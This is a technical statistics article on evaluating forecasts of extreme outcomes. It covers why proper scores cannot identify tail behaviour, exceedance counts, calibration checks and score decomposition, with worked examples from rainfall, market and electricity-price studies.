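A forecast can give the correct 0.99 quantile of daily rainfall and still be badly wrong about record-setting storms. The quantile score can identify the 0.99 quantile, but no proper score can reliably identify how a tail behaves in the limit, such as whether exceedance probabilities eventually fall exponentially or more slowly, as a power of the outcome.

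### The theorem and its proof

Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper score with finite expected values, any true distribution G, and any margin, however small, some forecast with a heavier tail than G has an expected score within that margin of the best. This holds if the forecaster may report mixtures and at least one distribution with a heavier tail than G. A distribution H has a heavier tail than G if the exceedance probability under G becomes negligible compared with that under H as the threshold rises, or if H extends to higher values than G.

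The proof uses a mixture M that draws from H with a small probability λ and from the true distribution G otherwise. Let S(F, G) be the expected score of a forecast F when outcomes come from G, with lower scores better.

1. Suppose that outcomes come from M. The score is proper, so M does at least as well as G: λS(M, H) + (1 − λ)S(M, G) ≤ λS(G, H) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).
2. Moving terms gives (1 − λ)[S(M, G) − S(G, G)] ≤ λ[S(G, H) − S(M, H)].
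3. When outcomes come from H, no forecast beats H. Replacing S(M, H) with the smaller S(H, H) can only raise the right-hand side.

The result is

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The left-hand side is the excess score of M when G is the true distribution. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on λ, so the excess score goes to zero as λ does. M still has a heavier tail than G for every positive λ, because exceedances of a high enough value come almost entirely from H.

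The theorem doesn't imply that every heavy-tailed forecast scores well. Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution still has a better expected score than any particular mixture, and an unlimited sample would reveal the difference. But the expected penalty for a wrong tail can be arbitrarily small, so no sample size is large enough to detect every wrong tail.

### Mixing in 0.1% of a heavy tail

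A simple example, which isn't from the paper, shows how little the mixture can cost. Let the truth be exponential with mean 1, and let H have exceedance probability (1 + y)^(−2), which also has mean 1. The forecaster reports a mixture with 0.1% of H, so the forecast probability of an outcome above y is

0.999e^(−y) + 0.001(1 + y)^(−2).

| Exceedance probability | True value | Value under the mixture |
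|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.605 | 4.607 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | 9.31 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 30.6 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 16.1 | 99.0 |

The 0.99 quantile changes by only 0.002, while the one-in-a-million value more than doubles. The forecast probability of an outcome above 30.6 is about 20 million times the true probability.

None of the usual scores penalises this noticeably. At level 0.99, the mixture's excess quantile score is about 0.00000002, compared with a lowest expected score of 0.046. By the sample-size formula, a test would need about 6.6 million expected exceedances to detect this difference. The excess CRPS is about 0.00000003, compared with a minimum of 0.5. The mixture's density is at least 99.9% of the true density everywhere, so its logarithmic score can be at most about 0.001 worse than the true distribution's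 on any observation.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous and just as hard to detect. If the mixture is true and the forecaster reports the plain exponential, the forecast puts the one-in-a-million value at 13.8 instead of 30.6. By the same reasoning, the excess score is at most λ times the bracket. With the CRPS, the excess is the same as before, because this score penalises the difference between two distributions equally whichever one is true.

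### Why the tail index is not elicitable

Brehmer and Strokorb show that even when forecasters report the tail index ξ itself, no score rewards the correct value. A mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions has the larger of their two tail indices, however small the share of the heavier-tailed one.

Suppose a strictly consistent score for the tail index existed, and consider two distributions with indices 0.25 and 0.5. Reporting 0.25 has the better expected score if all outcomes come from the lighter-tailed distribution, and reporting 0.5 does if they all come from the heavier-tailed one. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly as the heavier distribution's share rises from 0 to 1, so the two reports tie at some share in between. But the true index at that share is 0.5, so strict consistency requires reporting 0.5 to have the better expected score. The tie contradicts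 this, so no such score exists.

A quantile doesn't cause this contradiction because it moves gradually as the share changes. When two reports tie, the true quantile lies between them and scores better than both.

Expected shortfall can be elicited if forecasters also report a second feature, but this doesn't work for the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb prove, under mild conditions, that no finite list of elicitable features determines the tail index if those features change continuously as one distribution is mixed with another. For example, a forecaster could report a thousand quantiles correctly and still predict any tail beyond the highest one.

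### Earlier and later results

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already proved the result for the CRPS and its weighted versions. They wanted scores to reward the right tail index because a small error in it can matter a great deal. In their example, two distributions have the same median, 1, but tail indices of 1 and 1.1. The level exceeded with 1% probability is 99 for the first and 138 for the second.

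Their proof keeps the true distribution up to a high value u and replaces the tail above it. The excess CRPS is the integral of the squared difference between the two distribution functions, so only the part above u contributes. Suppose the true distribution is again exponential, u is its 0.99 quantile, and under the new tail the amounts above u follow the heavy distribution H. The excess CRPS is then 0.0000026, about 0.0005% of the minimum, but the one-in-a-million value rises from 13.8 to 103.6.

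Taillardat and colleagues claim too much when they bound the excess CRPS for every replacement tail, because at any fixed u, a tail that extends far enough can make the integral arbitrarily large. Their conclusion still holds, since for any one replacement tail with a finite mean, the excess goes to zero as u rises.

They also simulated a million cases in which each day's outcome is exponential but its scale varies from day to day. Pooled across days, the outcomes have a heavy tail with index 0.25. The ideal forecaster knows each day's scale. A forecaster who mixed 75% of the ideal forecast with 25% of the pooled distribution had a mean CRPS only 0.9% above the ideal, despite forecasting a heavy tail every day. Another forecaster correctly used exponential tails but made the scale 40% too large, and had a mean CRPS 6.7% above the ideal.

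Taillardat and colleagues object to this CRPS ranking because the second forecaster has the right type of tail. But someone who needs a 0.99 quantile would probably agree with the ranking. On a day when the true mean is 1, the mixed forecast's 0.99 quantile is about 23% too high, while the second forecaster's is 40% too high.

The first version of the paper gives another example, in which one forecaster doubles the extreme quantiles and another halves them. Taillardat and colleagues describe the two as indistinguishable, each with an expected CRPS of around 0.7, but their formula gives 0.79 for the doubled forecast and 0.68 for the halved one, compared with 0.58 for the ideal forecast. To tie with the doubled forecast, the second forecaster would have to multiply the extreme quantiles by about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

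One proposed alternative to the mean score is an index based on how the daily CRPS values are distributed when outcomes are very large. In a simulation, the index ranked the calibrated forecasters correctly, but it gave forecasters who exaggerated a better value than the ideal forecaster. It therefore can't replace a proper score unless the evaluator has already established that the forecasts are calibrated.

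*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows why using several proper scores doesn't solve the problem, even though a mixture that scores well under one might score badly under another. Suppose that, for every forecast with too heavy a tail, at least one score in a collection gave an excess of 0.01 or more. Those forecasts include a mixture with only 0.1% of H. By the inequality above, the bracket for the score that gave this excess would have to be at least 9.99. For a mixture with one part in a million of H, the bracket would have to be about 10,000, and the required value grows without limit as the share of H shrinks.

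The collection would therefore have to contain scores with arbitrarily large penalties for reporting G when H is true. No finite collection of scores with finite expected values can do this. An infinite collection might, but Allen and colleagues call the result "all or nothing" because it could show whether a tail was right but couldn't rank two forecasts with wrong tails. They propose checking calibration in the tail instead.

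### Scoring the ratios of the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, rank tail models by changing what the score evaluates. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the k largest observations and divide each by the next largest one after them, which acts as the threshold.
2. Replace each candidate model with the Pareto distribution that has the same tail index and starts at 1.
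3. Score that Pareto distribution on the k ratios and average the results.
4. Repeat this for many values of k, and rank the candidates over a range where their order is stable.

With the logarithmic score, a candidate with tail index ξ gets an average score of

ln ξ + (1 + 1/ξ)A,

where A is the average logarithm of the ratios. If the threshold is 10 and the three larger observations are 12, 15 and 30, the ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 3, and A is 0.56. A candidate with ξ = 0.5 scores 0.99 and one with ξ = 1 scores 1.12, so the lighter tail ranks first.

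The best value of ξ is A, the Hill estimator of the tail index, so the logarithmic ranking depends on the data only through A. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger present the Hill estimator as a special case of their approach and note that other scores are unlikely to be more precise.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. A mixture of two Pareto distributions with different indices isn't a Pareto distribution, so a forecaster can't hide a heavy tail by giving it a tiny weight in a mixture. The method reduces the mixture to its limiting tail before scoring it. The threshold also has to rise as the sample grows, so that eventually only the far tail of the data counts.

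The method needs strong assumptions. The observations must be independent and come from one heavy-tailed distribution, and k must grow with the sample while becoming an ever smaller share of it. Under these assumptions, the logarithmic score works for any positive tail index. The CRPS works only for indices below 1, and its usual normal approximation requires indices below 0.5. The theory doesn't cover forecasts that change with the weather or market volatility.

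Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tested the logarithmic score on data simulated from Fréchet and Burr distributions, with a true index of 1 and candidates of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. They ran 100 simulations for each sample size. With 100,000 Fréchet observations, the right candidate ranked first every time, whatever the value of k. With Burr data, it did so consistently only when k was a small share of the sample. With 1,000 observations, neither distribution gave a reliable ranking. The general pattern held when they let the scale of the data vary between 1 and 2.

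Small samples often fail to rank the right candidate first because the Hill estimator is noisy. Its standard error is about ξ/√k, even if the ratios follow a Pareto distribution exactly. With these four candidates, the right one would rank first about half the time with k = 50 and about nine times in ten with k = 300.

They also applied the method to 1,340 American car-injury claims. Of five candidate tail indices, 0.8 and 1 tied for first, ahead of 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The two tied indices imply very different extreme quantiles. If the Pareto tail starts at the 0.95 quantile, the 0.99 quantile is 3.6 times the 0.95 quantile with an index of 0.8 and 5 times with an index of 1. For the 0.9999 quantile, the factors are 144 and 500.

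The method also can't rank forecasts of the 0.99 quantile, because a forecaster who doubles every quantile keeps the same tail index and gets the same score. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger offer a version that scores the model's own distribution above the threshold instead of its Pareto limit. This version retains more information about moderately high values, but it still doesn't check how often outcomes exceed the threshold.

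The method also does not reveal a hidden tail in a sample of ordinary size. If outcomes follow the mixture with 0.1% of H, the heavy component supplies most of the exceedances only above about 12, a value that one outcome in 85,000 exceeds. An evaluator would need more than four million observations to expect 50 above 12.

### At 0.99, at 0.999 and beyond

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often want the tail index only to estimate a high quantile, which is a less extreme property and can be elicited. They also warn that elicitability isn't enough, because realised scores may vary so much that practical samples are too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on machine-learning forecasts of whole distributions, mentions both the theorem and the need for large samples among its limitations.

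The theorem is therefore not a reason to avoid ranking forecasts of the 0.99 or 0.999 quantile, because a small enough excess quantile score normally implies a small error at either level.

However, a forecast that ties with the truth at 0.99 can have large errors further out. The forecast that switches from the exponential to H at the 0.99 quantile has exactly the right value there, so it ties with the truth on every observation. Its 0.999 quantile is 6.77 instead of 6.91, a 2% error that would take about 1.6 million observations to detect. That error suggests that the forecast slightly understates the risk, but its 0.9999 quantile is 13.6 instead of 9.2, which greatly overstates the risk.

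Far enough into the tail, the lack of data becomes a problem long before the theorem does. Suppose the mixture is the true distribution, and two forecasters report the one-in-a-million value as 13.8 and 30.6, the second of which is correct. In a sample of 2,500 independent days, there is a 98.6% chance that no outcome exceeds 13.8, in which case the first forecaster gets the better quantile score.

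## What do exceedance counts and calibration checks add to the score?

A score ranks forecasters against each other. An evaluator can also check one forecaster alone, because outcomes should exceed a 0.99 quantile forecast 1% of the time. A forecaster that meets this target is calibrated.

### Counting exceptions

The simplest check is the binomial test. If the forecast is correct and days are independent, the number of exceedances in 250 days follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5. The test uses the probability that a correct forecast would have at least as many exceedances as were observed. This probability is 10.8% for five exceedances, 4.1% for six and 1.4% for seven, so a one-sided test at the 5% significance level rejects the forecast if there are six or more. One year of data is not enough to reject a forecast as too high at the same level, because even a correct forecast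 has no exceedances in 8% of years.

The Basel Committee's rules for banks sort the same count into three "traffic-light" zones. Up to four exceptions in 250 days is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. A bank outside the green zone generally has to hold more capital. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result.

| True exceedance rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
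|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 1% | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model with twice the correct exceedance rate stays green in 44% of years, so a single green result is weak evidence that a model is correct. A red result is strong evidence against a model, because a correct one would turn red only about once in 4,000 years. That figure assumes that days are independent, but a market crash can produce several exceedances in a week, and the binomial test treats each as separate evidence.

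The count is still far more sensitive to a doubled exceedance rate than a score comparison is. A test that rejects at seven or more exceedances detects the doubling in 24% of one-year samples. In Bauer's simulations, the Diebold-Mariano test detected it in only 2.5% of them.

### Why counting needs fewer exceedances

Suppose a forecast is wrong by a small constant amount Δ. Its exceedance probability then differs from 1 − τ by about (1 − τ)hΔ, where h is the tail hazard. Over n observations, the expected count is off by n(1 − τ)hΔ, and the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of n(1 − τ). Setting the first equal to z times the second gives

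n(1 − τ) ≈ z² / (hΔ)².

The same formula for a score comparison with the true quantile had 4z² in place of z², so the count needs about a quarter as many exceedances. The difference comes from outcomes that fall between the wrong forecast and the true quantile. Each of them changes the exceedance count by one, but changes the score's weighted count by a fraction that averages about a half. The error therefore shifts the weighted count by half as much, with about the same noise, so the score comparison needs about four times the sample size.

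If hΔ is 0.5, the count needs about 31 expected exceedances for 80% power, and the score comparison needs about 126. For larger errors, the ratio between the two depends on the direction of the error. With exponential outcomes of mean 1 at level 0.99, the count would need about 2,200 days to detect a forecast that is 0.5 too low, and the score comparison would need about 10,400. If the forecast is 0.5 too high, the count would need about 4,400 days and the score comparison about 12,400.

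Counts also show whether a forecast is too low or too high, which a score difference does not. In an earlier example, one forecast was 0.5 too low and the other 0.5 too high, and telling them apart by score took 1,500 years of trading days. Counting exceedances would reveal the error in the low forecast in about nine years and in the high one in about eighteen.

### Equal counts, unequal information

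A forecaster can pass an exceedance count check without any skill. Forecasting an absurdly high value on 99 days and an absurdly low one on the hundredth gives an exceedance rate of exactly 1%.

Honest forecasters can also have the same exceedance rate but differ greatly in value. In *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) compare two forecasters who both report the correct quantile given what they know, where one knows everything the other knows and possibly more. Outcomes exceed both forecasts at the correct rate, but the better-informed forecaster has the lower expected score under any strictly consistent score, unless the two forecasts always coincide.

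The better-informed forecaster's report has the lowest possible expected score given everything that forecaster knows. The other forecaster's report is a number the better-informed one could have chosen, so its expected score given the same information can't be lower. This is true in every situation, so it is also true on average over all situations.

The earlier example of equally frequent calm and turbulent days, with exponential outcomes of mean 1 and mean 5, shows how large the difference can be. A forecaster who knows the type of day reports 4.61 on calm days and 23.03 on turbulent ones. A forecaster who doesn't know it reports 19.56 every day, which is the 0.99 quantile of all days together. Outcomes exceed this constant forecast on 2% of turbulent days and practically never on calm ones, or on 1% of days overall. The constant forecast has an expected score of 0.216, compared with 0.138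 for the informed forecaster.

Many evaluators also test whether exceedances are independent over time, since a forecast that ignores volatility tends to have several close together. Holzmann and Eulert point out that this test doesn't fully account for information either. If each day in the example is calm or turbulent at random, regardless of the day before, the constant forecast's exceedances are independent and occur on 1% of days, so it would pass both tests however long the record was.

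By the earlier normal approximation, the score would detect the difference between the two forecasters with 80% power after only about 120 days. That number is rough because one or two exceedances would occur in that time, but most of the evidence comes from calm days, on nearly all of which the score penalizes the constant forecast for being about 15 too high. Bauer's constant-volatility model was easy to detect for the same reason.

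Holzmann and Eulert also connect the gain to expected shortfall. The lowest expected score at level 0.99 is 0.01 times the gap between the expected shortfall and the mean, so better information lowers the average expected shortfall. In the example, it falls from 24.6 to 16.8, so a bank that held reserves equal to its expected shortfall would need about a third less on average.

Their result assumes that both forecasters use their information correctly. A badly fitted model with more data can still score worse than a simple one, as the comparison of US growth forecasts in the first section showed. Extra information can also change the rest of the distribution without moving the 0.99 quantile, in which case the quantile score stays the same.

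### Splitting the score

Calibration and information both affect the quantile score, and an evaluator can separate them. Bentzien and Friederichs (2014), in *The quantile score and its decomposition*, split the mean score into three parts:

mean score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

An evaluator can calculate them as follows:

1. Find the single constant forecast with the best score over all cases, which is the sample quantile of all the outcomes. Its mean score is the uncertainty.
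2. Group the cases into bins with similar forecasts, and replace the forecasts in each bin with the sample quantile of that bin's outcomes. These are the recalibrated forecasts.
3. Subtract the recalibrated forecasts' mean score from the uncertainty. The difference is the resolution, the gain from telling different situations apart.
4. Subtract the recalibrated forecasts' mean score from that of the original forecasts. The difference is the reliability, the penalty for poor calibration. Despite its name, lower is better.

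The table applies this to the expected scores in the example and adds a third forecaster, who knows the type of day but always reports a value 20% too low.

| Forecaster | Exceedance rate | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Informed | 1.0% | 0 | 0.077 | 0.216 | 0.138 |
| Informed, 20% too low | 2.5% | 0.018 | 0.077 | 0.216 | 0.156 |

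The third forecaster has a much better expected score than the constant forecaster, even though it would leave the green zone in about three years out of four and the constant forecaster would usually stay in it. The split also helps identify a remedy. Raising all of the third forecaster's values by a quarter would make them correct, but no single adjustment of the constant forecast would add the information it lacks.

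The split is much less trustworthy on real data at level 0.99. Step 2 fits a quantile to each bin and scores it on the same outcomes, so the recalibrated forecasts look better than they should. This inflates both reliability and resolution, biases that Bentzien and Friederichs discuss briefly. In a bin of 100 or fewer cases, no constant forecast scores better than the largest outcome. For exponential outcomes with mean 1, the largest outcome's expected score on the same data is 9% below the true quantile's in a bin of 100, 24% below in a bin of 50 and 44% below in a bin of 20.

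If a year of trading days is split into five bins of 50, a perfect forecaster would appear to lose about 0.011 to poor calibration, which is more than the 0.006 that a forecast 20% too low actually loses. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but hides resolution, because each bin then mixes days with different true quantiles.

Gneiting and Resin (2021) use isotonic regression in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* to avoid choosing bins. The method requires only that the recalibrated value never decreases as the original forecast rises. An algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher recalibrated value than the next group, the algorithm merges the two and calculates a new quantile for the merged group. The data thus determine the groups, and the three estimated parts, which Gneiting and Resin call miscalibration,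 discrimination and uncertainty, can't be negative.

One of their examples uses forecasts of the mean, scored by squared error. A ridge regression predicted the size of a butterfly population with an error of 0.224, compared with 0.263 for a simple baseline. Miscalibration was almost equal, at 0.033 for the regression and 0.031 for the baseline, but discrimination was 0.502 for the regression and 0.461 for the baseline. The regression's lower error therefore came from better discrimination.

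Requiring that values never decrease limits overfitting but doesn't remove it. The algorithm still finds the non-decreasing adjustment that best fits the observed outcomes, and a single large outcome can determine the 0.99 quantile of a whole group. Gneiting and Resin use resampling to show how far a calibrated forecast could depart from perfect calibration by chance, and at level 0.99 that range will often be wide.

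### Calibration beyond one quantile

A count of exceedances at the 0.99 level doesn't show how far outcomes exceed the forecast. Allen and colleagues developed tail calibration to check this for forecasters who provide a whole distribution. They choose a high threshold t and ask two questions.

The evaluator first checks how often outcomes exceed the threshold t by dividing the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. This occurrence ratio should be close to one. If ten outcomes exceed t and the forecast probabilities add up to five, the ratio is two, so the forecast probabilities were on average half as large as they should have been.

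The second question is how severe the exceedances are. For an outcome y above t, the evaluator calculates

[F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

where F is the forecast distribution function. This is the forecast probability that an outcome above t would be no larger than y. Suppose a forecast gives a 4% chance of more than 10 millimetres of rain and a 1% chance of more than 18, and 18 millimetres fall. With a threshold of 10, the value is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. If the forecasts are right about severity, these values spread evenly between zero and one. If the forecast tails are too light, too many values are close to one.

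The definition combines the two questions in one ratio. The numerator is the probability that an outcome exceeds t and has a severity value of at most u, where u is any number between zero and one. The denominator is the average forecast probability of exceeding t. A forecast has probabilistic tail calibration if this ratio approaches u, for every u, as t rises to the highest possible outcome.

The diagnostic plot shows the combined ratio against u, with one curve per threshold. Calibrated forecasts give curves near the diagonal, and the height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. A curve below the diagonal can mean that the forecasts overestimate the probability of exceeding t or underestimate severity, so Allen and colleagues also plot the two parts of the ratio separately.

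Like a count, this check doesn't measure how much information a forecast uses. Allen and colleagues applied it to the simulation with exponential outcomes whose scale varies from day to day. The forecaster who always reported the pooled distribution passed, while the one who knew each day's scale but exaggerated it by 40% failed. The pooled forecast failed only when they grouped the days by scale and checked each group separately.

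A finite sample also cannot check the limit in the definition. The forecast from the last section that mixes 0.1% of a heavy tail into a true exponential lacks tail calibration, because its occurrence ratio eventually falls to zero. But at the true one-in-a-thousand value the ratio is still 0.985, and detecting the difference from 1 would take roughly 35,000 exceedances.

### Rainfall at 112 European stations

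Larger errors do show up in real data. Allen and colleagues evaluated one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecast and observation. The starting point was a set of 51 simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared four forecasts:

- the raw set of simulations,
- a smoothed version, which fits a logistic distribution to their mean and spread,
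- a statistically corrected version with a logistic distribution,
- a statistically corrected version with a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which allows a heavier tail.

The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, or roughly the 0.97, 0.99 and 0.995 quantiles of past observations. The raw forecasts were poorly calibrated, especially at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved calibration in the tail but worsened it overall. The corrected logistic forecasts were much better calibrated overall, but their tails were too light. In the diagnostic plots, only the corrected GEV forecasts looked calibrated both overall and in the tail.

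The mean CRPS, which depends little on the tail, did not reflect this problem. It was about 1% better for the corrected logistic forecasts than for the GEV forecasts.

At 10 and 15 millimetres, every method except the corrected GEV had p-values of practically zero in tests of both occurrence and severity. The corrected GEV also failed some tests, with p-values at the three thresholds of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. The tests treat the observations as independent, but one weather system can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the true p-values are probably higher. This dependence can't easily explain the large, consistent failures of the other three methods, but the GEV's borderline results could be noise.

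### Waiting times between price changes

High-frequency markets provide enough data to compare exceedance rates and quantile scores directly. *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level—slope matching* (Lee, 2026) forecasts how long a price will take to change again. An exceedance here is a wait longer than the forecast.

The data cover regular US trading hours in May and June 2025 for two assets, futures on the S&P 500 stock index and shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lee recorded how long each asset's price took to move by half a tick (the standard minimum price step), one tick and two ticks, which gives six samples. Even in the smallest sample, a correct 0.99 forecast should have more than a thousand exceedances.

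Lee compares three models. In the new power-law model, each price change makes further changes more likely, and this effect fades as a power of the elapsed time. In an older model, the effect fades exponentially. The third, the autoregressive conditional duration (ACD) model, adjusts the expected wait between price changes according to recent waits. Lee fits each model to the previous 5,000 waits, uses it to forecast the next 100 one at a time, and then refits it.

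The power-law model had the exceedance rate closest to 1% in all six samples. The table compares it with the ACD model, and a positive score difference means the power-law model did worse.

| Sample | Exceedance rate, power-law | Exceedance rate, ACD | Score difference at 0.90 | Score difference at 0.99 | 95% interval at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P futures, half tick | 1.68% | 2.58% | +11.8% | +3.3% | 0.6% to 5.1% |
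| S&P futures, one tick | 1.55% | 2.18% | +6.2% | +4.7% | 3.7% to 5.8% |
| S&P futures, two ticks | 1.03% | 1.53% | +0.7% | −0.9% | −2.2% to 1.0% |
| Nvidia, half tick | 1.51% | 2.48% | +4.6% | −4.2% | −6.8% to −2.1% |
| Nvidia, one tick | 1.75% | 2.21% | +5.6% | +6.9% | 5.1% to 8.7% |
| Nvidia, two ticks | 1.37% | 1.80% | +1.5% | +0.3% | −1.0% to 1.5% |

At level 0.90, the ACD model had the better score in all six samples, though one of the differences was not significant. At 0.99, it was significantly better in three samples and significantly worse in one, with no significant difference in the other two. Choosing the model with the better exceedance rate would therefore often have selected the one with the worse quantile score. The power-law model had both a better exceedance rate and a better 0.99 score than the exponential model in five of the six samples.

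The ACD model probably makes up for its poor calibration with better resolution. It also had the lowest mean squared error in all six samples, which suggests that it follows changes in market activity more closely. If so, multiplying its 0.99 forecasts by a constant above one might improve its score further, although Lee doesn't test this.

The calibration errors are clearly larger than noise. In the half-tick and one-tick samples, the power-law model's average daily distance from 1% equals the amount by which its average rate exceeds 1%, so its rate must have been above 1% on practically every day. The differences in calibration between the models also exceed the noise, though only barely in the comparison with the exponential model in the two-tick futures sample.

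The score differences are somewhat less certain. Lee estimated the intervals by resampling blocks of five trading days, but each sample covers only 29 to 43 days, or six to nine blocks. Lee also did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. The one-tick differences are large enough to remain significant if the intervals are somewhat wrong, but the half-tick difference for the futures may not be. In the two-tick futures sample, adding back seven days that Lee had excluded for having too few forecasts made the power-law model significantly better at 0.99.

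### British electricity prices in 2025

Good calibration and a poor tail score also occurred together in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026), which forecast hourly prices in Great Britain's day-ahead auction. Agrawal and O'Sullivan developed the models on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on all 8,759 hours of 2025. The highest level was 0.95, so the study has no direct evidence about 0.99.

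The main models were a neural network that processes the day's hours in sequence (an LSTM) and a quantile regression forest, which builds its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions. A standard autoregressive benchmark, LEAR-QRA, provided a third set of forecasts. The researchers also combined all three, weighting them with a regression at each quantile level. Scores in the table are in pounds per megawatt-hour, and the 90% interval runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile forecasts.

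| Model | Prices inside the 90% interval | Quantile score at 0.05 | Quantile score at 0.95 | Inside the interval when the price exceeded £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR-QRA | 89.3% | 1.86 | 1.70 | 6% |
| Forest | 91.7% | 1.17 | 1.22 | 71% |
| Neural network | 89.5% | 1.17 | 1.39 | 12% |
| Combination | 90.0% | 1.06 | 1.15 | 65% |

Agrawal and O'Sullivan report separate miss rates for each tail only for the neural network and its recalibrated versions. Prices exceeded the network's 0.95 forecast in 4.7% of hours, or about 412 times when 438 were expected. This shortfall is within sampling noise even if all hours were independent. Yet the network's score at 0.95 was 14% worse than the forest's and 21% worse than the combination's.

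The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the scores, even though it looks more dramatic. It covers only hours selected by their outcome, which brings back the forecaster's dilemma. The problem remains even though Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed the £200 threshold before looking at the test year. Even a perfect 0.95 forecast has 438 expected exceedances, so it could have missed all 52 hours above £200.

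The researchers then tried to correct the network's intervals by conformal recalibration, which shifts each bound according to recent forecast errors. The version they updated daily changed the miss rate below the interval from 5.8% to 4.8% and the rate above it from 4.7% to 5.2%, bringing both closer to the intended 5%. But the interval score, which equals 20 times the sum of the quantile scores at 0.05 and 0.95, rose slightly from 51.2 to 51.7. The method shifts the upper bound by the same amount in every hour of the day, so it can't help predict which hours will have a price spike. The combination lowered the interval score to 44.1 with intervals of almost the same average width as the network's.

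It is unclear whether the differences at 0.95 exceed the noise. Diebold-Mariano tests on the CRPS found no significant difference between the network and the forest (p = 0.19), but the combination was significantly better than the network (p = 0.01). Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not run these tests at the tail levels. The gap between the network and the forest at 0.95 adds up to about £1,500 over the year. Sixteen hours could produce this gap if, in each hour, the price exceeded both forecasts and the forest's forecast was £100 higher than the network's. The high prices were concentrated in January, so those hours could come from a few episodes.
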